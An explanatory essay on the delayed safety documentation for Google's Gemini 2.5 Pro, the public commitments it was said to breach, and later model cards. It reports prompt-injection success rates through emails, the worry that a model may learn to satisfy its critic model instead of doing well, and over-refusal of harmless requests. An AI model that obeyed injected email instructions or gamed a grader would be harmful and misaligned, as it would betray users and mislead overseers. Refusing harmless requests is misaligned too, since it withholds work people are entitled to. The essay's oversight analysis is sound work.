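Gemini Diffusion was an experimental model that generated text using diffusion, the method Veo uses for video. An ordinary language model writes one token at a time, while a diffusion model fills in a whole block of text over several passes. This can be much faster because each pass can fill in many tokens. Mowshowitz included Gemini Diffusion's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, in his roundup's section on jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's restrictions.

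## Google's model cards and what Zvi said about their timing

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, eight weeks before I/O, without publishing any safety results. The first model card followed on 16 April. By the conference, Google had replaced the model once and updated the card at least twice. It published the technical report, a longer paper on the whole Gemini 2.5 family, about four weeks after the conference.

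### How long the documents took

PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* gives the most detailed chronology of the first weeks. PauseAI campaigns for a pause in developing more powerful AI, so it is not neutral about Google, but the date on the first card matches its account. Willison (2025) recorded the 6 May version, which Google called its "I/O edition", in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*. In June, he noted the finished model and the technical report together in *Gemini 2.5*.

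| Date in 2025 | What Google released | Days since 25 March |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled "experimental" | 0 |
| 16 April | First model card, six pages | 22 |
| 28 April | Updated card, which mentions outside testers | 34 |
| 6 May | New preview of the model | 42 |
| 9 May | Updated card covering the new preview | 45 |
| 20 May | Announcements at I/O | 56 |
| 5 June | Another preview | 72 |
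| About 17 June | Finished model and technical report | About 84 |
| 1 August | Deep Think, with its own card | 129 |

Google's delay varied by document. Google published a basic model card 22 days after releasing the model. Results on the most severe risks were available by 9 May, at most 45 days after release. The technical report took about twelve weeks, and by then Google had released two newer versions of the model.

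The first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) was mostly benchmark scores and general descriptions. Its safety figures came from five automated tests and showed only how the model differed from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's answers to text prompts broke Google's content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. The card didn't give the older model's rate, so readers can't tell whether violations were rare or common.

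The card also listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind's policy for testing models for severe risks and responding to the results. It did not include the test results. Google promised further reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon".

### The promises and Google's reply

Critics accused Google of breaking public promises. At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies had agreed to publish reports on all significant new public releases more powerful than the current industry frontier. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, important limitations, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises*, written in the week of the release, argued that this commitment clearly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro because Google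 itself had called the model state of the art.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. It agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to report publicly on the model's capabilities, limitations and suitable uses, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders such as governments played in the assessment. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, also cited a similar promise from October 2023, when Google accepted a voluntary code drawn up by the G7 countries.

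The passages that critics quoted set no deadline for publication, so on a strict reading, a late report arguably still meets the promise. But a late report is much less useful when a model may have a successor within weeks.

Google first told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release and that documentation was "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that, after the card appeared, Google called any suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". Google said it would publish a more detailed technical report when the finished model came out, and that it planned one such report per model family.

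Kevin Bankston, who advises on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and offered two explanations for the missing results. Either Google had released its most powerful model before finishing the safety tests, or it had finished them and now had a policy of withholding the results until the full release. He also worried that one report per model family would leave out specialised versions, such as those adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

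Google's competitors also had gaps in their safety reporting. Kahn and Nolan reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was similarly short and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI had also released its Deep Research tool weeks before publishing the tool's system card. This makes Google's conduct less unusual, but its promises did not depend on other companies keeping theirs.

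### Mowshowitz's first response

In *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* (state of the art), Mowshowitz recommended the model above all others for reasoning. But he also wrote that he was "highly disappointed" in Google for failing to document it, and pointed out that Gemini 2.0 had had the same problem. He called the failure irresponsible and bad marketing, since a company with the best model should want people to read about it.

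Mowshowitz quoted an exchange between two people who follow AI policy. Peter Wildeford thought the missing information was a bad norm but not yet a concern, while Thomas Woodside thought it was already a concern. Anthropic had measured a 2.1-fold "uplift", the improvement a model gives its users, on its biological tests and considered anything below 2.8-fold acceptable. Google's model might have exceeded a similar limit, and nobody outside the company could tell. Mowshowitz sided with Woodside because he saw not knowing whether there was a problem now as a problem in itself.

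Mowshowitz put the missing card down to "operational incompetence" and did not suspect a cover-up. Google is generally reluctant to share information about its products. His evidence was how badly Google had publicised the model itself. One user he quoted, Kevin Lacker, opened the Gemini app and got a popup about a different feature. The explanation is plausible, but a company that can't publish a six-page document on time may also have trouble with harder safety procedures.

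In early April, Google's head of product for Gemini gave TechCrunch another reason for the missing card, saying the release was "experimental". Mowshowitz had already addressed that label in his post, where he called the launch "a rather widespread release". Anyone could use the model for free, and Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind had announced that it would be the first experimental model with higher usage limits and billing, so that developers could put it to serious use.

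Google's documents weaken the excuse further. The benchmark scores in the April card came from the experimental model of 25 March. In a footnote to the May version, Google explained that it had renamed the model from "Preview" to "Experimental (03-25)". Google had therefore changed only the model's label between the TechCrunch interview and the first card. An experimental label can justify a delay when only a few selected testers have access, as with Deep Think that May. It is a weak reason for delay when a model is open to everyone, since the risk depends on who can use the model and what they can do with it.

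Mowshowitz was more generous in April, when Google published a 145-page paper on how it planned to keep advanced AI safe. In *On Google's Safety Plan*, he gave the company "kudos" for writing the plan down and sharing it, and said he could not have produced such a document in a reasonable amount of time. His complaint in March was therefore about what Google disclosed with a particular model, not about a lack of ideas on safety.

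### What Google had tested, and when

Whether the late card was more than a paperwork matter depends on which tests Google had run before releasing the model, since publishing results does not make a model safer. Google's updated *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, helps establish which tests those were.

The Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, thresholds at which a model could add a serious risk of severe harm unless Google takes precautions. In early 2025 they covered four areas:

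- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- deceptive behaviour by the model itself

Google also sets a lower "alert threshold" for each level as an early warning. If a model stays below this threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular round of tests will stay below the critical level. It calls this an assumption of approximate continuity and, for details, refers readers to the safety plan that Mowshowitz had praised.

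Google relied on this reasoning for Gemini 2.5, writing in the May card that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 "gave us confidence" that the new model was unlikely to reach a critical level. The card does not give dates for the tests on Gemini 2.5 itself. The April card had listed the framework's tests among evaluations "held prior to release", but the May version left out the words "prior to release" and discussed those tests separately. In its statement to Fortune, Google had mentioned internal development tests and "assurance evaluations", which people outside the development team carry out, but not the framework.

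"We tested it before release" could therefore refer mainly to ordinary content tests, with Google inferring the severe risks from an older model. This doesn't prove that Google tested for severe risks too late, but a card published on 25 March would have let outside experts question that inference while the release was still news.

Google's published results for Gemini 2.5 were mostly reassuring. The model reached no critical capability level, but it did reach the alert threshold for the first level of "cyber uplift", which concerns how much a model helps attackers. Google concluded that models might reach the critical level itself "in the foreseeable future", and said it would test more often and speed up its precautions.

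Google repeated only some of the cybersecurity tests and a child safety assessment on the 6 May preview. It relied on the March model's results for weapons, AI research and deception. This was reasonable if the two models were as similar as their benchmark scores suggested. On one set of 48 cybersecurity challenges, the March model solved 21 and the May model solved 22.

The ordinary safety scores are harder to interpret because Google improved its automated tests between the two cards, which changed the figures even for the same March model. That model's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro in avoiding text violations rose from 3.6 to 7.0 percentage points, and its advantage on image prompts fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google warned readers not to compare the two sets of results directly. The corrections were about as large as the improvements Google was reporting, which is a good reason to treat a single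 card's figures with caution.

### His reading of the technical report

Mowshowitz reviewed the technical report in June, in the same post as the new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. From the safety section, he concluded that Google cared much more about "don't embarrass Google" concerns than about severe risks. One of his examples was the list of content that Gemini should refuse to produce, which groups medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus with hate speech and sexually explicit material.

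The May card contains better evidence for his view. Google listed the model's main known safety limitations as its tendency to refuse harmless requests and its sometimes "preachy" tone. The early warning Gemini had set off about cyberattacks appears in a separate section, so a reader who looked only at the list of limitations would miss it. Still, Google gave the severe risks their own section, with definitions, scores and a description of its methods, so Mowshowitz's complaint is fairer as a comment on emphasis than as a claim that Google ignored them.

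He also thought Google's content filters still let through some harmful answers and blocked some harmless ones, though he conceded that this was better than erring mainly in one direction. He worried about Google's training method too, which uses a second model as a critic to grade answers. He thought Google needed to take much more care that the first model didn't simply learn to satisfy the critic.

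#### Prompt injection

At I/O, Google called Gemini 2.5 its "most secure model family to date", citing better protection against indirect prompt injection through material such as emails. Mowshowitz found the results in the technical report "quite poor". He wrote that nobody would want an attacker's email to have a 4.2% chance of working, "let alone 30% or 60%".

The two assessments are compatible, because a model can be more secure than its predecessors and still not secure enough. Even the lowest of those rates is a problem when attackers can try repeatedly. If each email had an independent 4.2% chance of success, an attacker who sent fifty would have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and an email provider may block many of them first. But Google was planning to have Gemini read people's inboxes and draft their replies, where attackers can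 send as many emails as they like. Mowshowitz wondered why such attacks were not already more common.

#### Weapons and AI research

Google offered the reassurance on weapons that many of Gemini 2.5's answers were already available from Gemini 2.0. Mowshowitz was uneasy about this because he thought it risked "frog boiling". If Google compares each model only with the last one, each increase looks small while the total keeps growing.

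He was right to object, and Google's own definition supports him. A model reaches the critical level for weapons if it substantially increases the ability of someone with few resources to cause mass casualties. In the May card, Google specifies that the comparison is with using no generative AI at all. Gemini 2.0's capabilities are therefore irrelevant to whether Gemini 2.5 has reached that level. Google's stronger argument was that the model did not "consistently or completely" get users through the most difficult stages.

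A model reaches one of Google's critical levels for AI research if it could at least double the pace of AI development. Google answered "likely no" on whether Gemini 2.5 had reached this level, and Mowshowitz appreciated the admission that it couldn't be ruled out. The summary table in the May card had simply marked the level as not reached. Mowshowitz would have been surprised if Gemini 2.5 had reached it but suggested that Gemini 3 should. He also expected Google to change the criteria as scores rose, though he hoped to be wrong.

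In the same post, he wrote that Google kept releasing new versions of its frontier models with "no real explanation" and automatically redirecting users' requests to them. He doubted this was "the most responsible tactic".

### The lawmakers' letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter from 60 members of the UK parliament to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signers came from several parties and included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron. They wrote that releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent".

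According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the letter asked Google to define deployment as the point when the public can use a model and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. The first request would prevent Google from using "experimental" or "preview" as a reason to delay reports, and the second would add the deadline missing from the existing promises.

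PauseAI argued that Google had violated the spirit of the Seoul commitment to assess risks before deployment, because the first model card came almost a month after release (actually 22 days) and did not mention outside testing. It also argued that Google had explicitly violated the commitment to explain how governments and other outsiders took part. Reporters had asked whether the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had examined Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google had not answered. The updated card mentioned "third party external testers" without naming them.

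The second accusation is stronger. The commitment requires a company to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", so Google could have satisfied it by replying that no government had tested the model. The commitment to assess risks is more open to interpretation, because it calls for companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate".

In an online argument about the letter, one reader doubted that Google had necessarily broken a commitment, since a promise to report a model's capabilities doesn't require a report on the day of release. Another replied with PauseAI's two points and added that Google had by then told Time magazine it shared the model with the UK institute only after the March release. An institute that sees a model after the public does can still find problems, but it can't influence the decision to release. The first reader then accepted that, on balance,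 Google had not fully complied with the Seoul commitments, and added, "Maybe I just don't care much about these particular commitments."

That last remark is reasonable, because a company can break a voluntary promise without its model being dangerous, and Google's published results did not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. But these promises were a large part of what governments had to rely on. Transformer argued that when companies regulate themselves, transparency is the only way to enforce good practice. If a company can decide afterwards which releases its promises cover, outsiders can enforce very little.

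### Deep Think and Gemini 3

Google published the card for Deep Think without delay on 1 August, the day the model opened to Ultra subscribers, as Willison noted. The findings were also more serious this time. In its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), Google reported that the model knew enough about some weapons scenarios to reach the early alert threshold. Google had not yet determined whether the model had also reached the critical level.

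| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March version) | Deep Think (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity skills | 21 of 48 solved | 27 of 48 solved |
| Autonomous cyberattacks, hard tasks | 1 of 13 solved | 3 of 13 solved |
| AI research tasks (average normalised score) | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Critical level for weapons | Not reached | Undecided |

Google released the model anyway, with extra precautions. It trained the model and set up its systems to block dangerous answers, monitored use for serious abuse, and restricted or closed offending accounts. It also had testers try to get around these protections. The capability tests had used the model without the protections, so the results show what the model could do if they failed. Google added that actually making such weapons also takes restricted materials and specialised skills.

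The finding gave reason to doubt the continuity assumption. In May, Google had written that it was confident, based on its tests of Gemini 2.5, that models developed before the next regular round of tests were unlikely to reach the other critical levels. Twelve weeks later, it could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level for weapons. As a safeguard, the framework calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in ability, and Google ran them. But the case shows how quickly an inference from an older model can go out of date, and it makes Mowshowitz's worry about gradual increases look well founded.

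Google again published a safety report promptly when it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The Stack's launch-day article, *Google releases Gemini 3, launches Antigravity platform*, linked to the separate report and recommended it as an antidote to the hype. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses a version of the framework that Google had revised in September. Harmful manipulation had joined weapons, cyberattacks and AI research as a main area of risk, and Google described its approach to misaligned models as exploratory. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach any critical level, so by Google's assessment Mowshowitz's guess about AI research had been too early.

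Mowshowitz reviewed the Gemini 3 model card and safety report separately. One reader thanked him for pointing out many places where the card needed more detail. Another commenter on his newsletter credited Google with publishing safety results at release instead of a month later, but found it "disappointing how little we know about external testing". Google still had not named the outside testers. The commenter suggested that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic facts on launch day, even if their full reports took longer.

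Naming the testers would be a modest change that helps readers, who can't judge an anonymous tester's expertise or independence, or ask what the tester was allowed to examine. Some details of weapons tests should stay secret, but the name of the organisation that ran them rarely needs to.

Google still reuses results from one model to the next. It did not run a full set of severe-risk tests on Gemini 3 Flash, because the model was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro, which had already passed. This is a safer inference than the one Google made in March 2025, when it used an older model's results as evidence that a stronger successor was safe. But reusing results makes the documents harder to follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, the card for a 2026 model, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for acceptable uses and further limitations.
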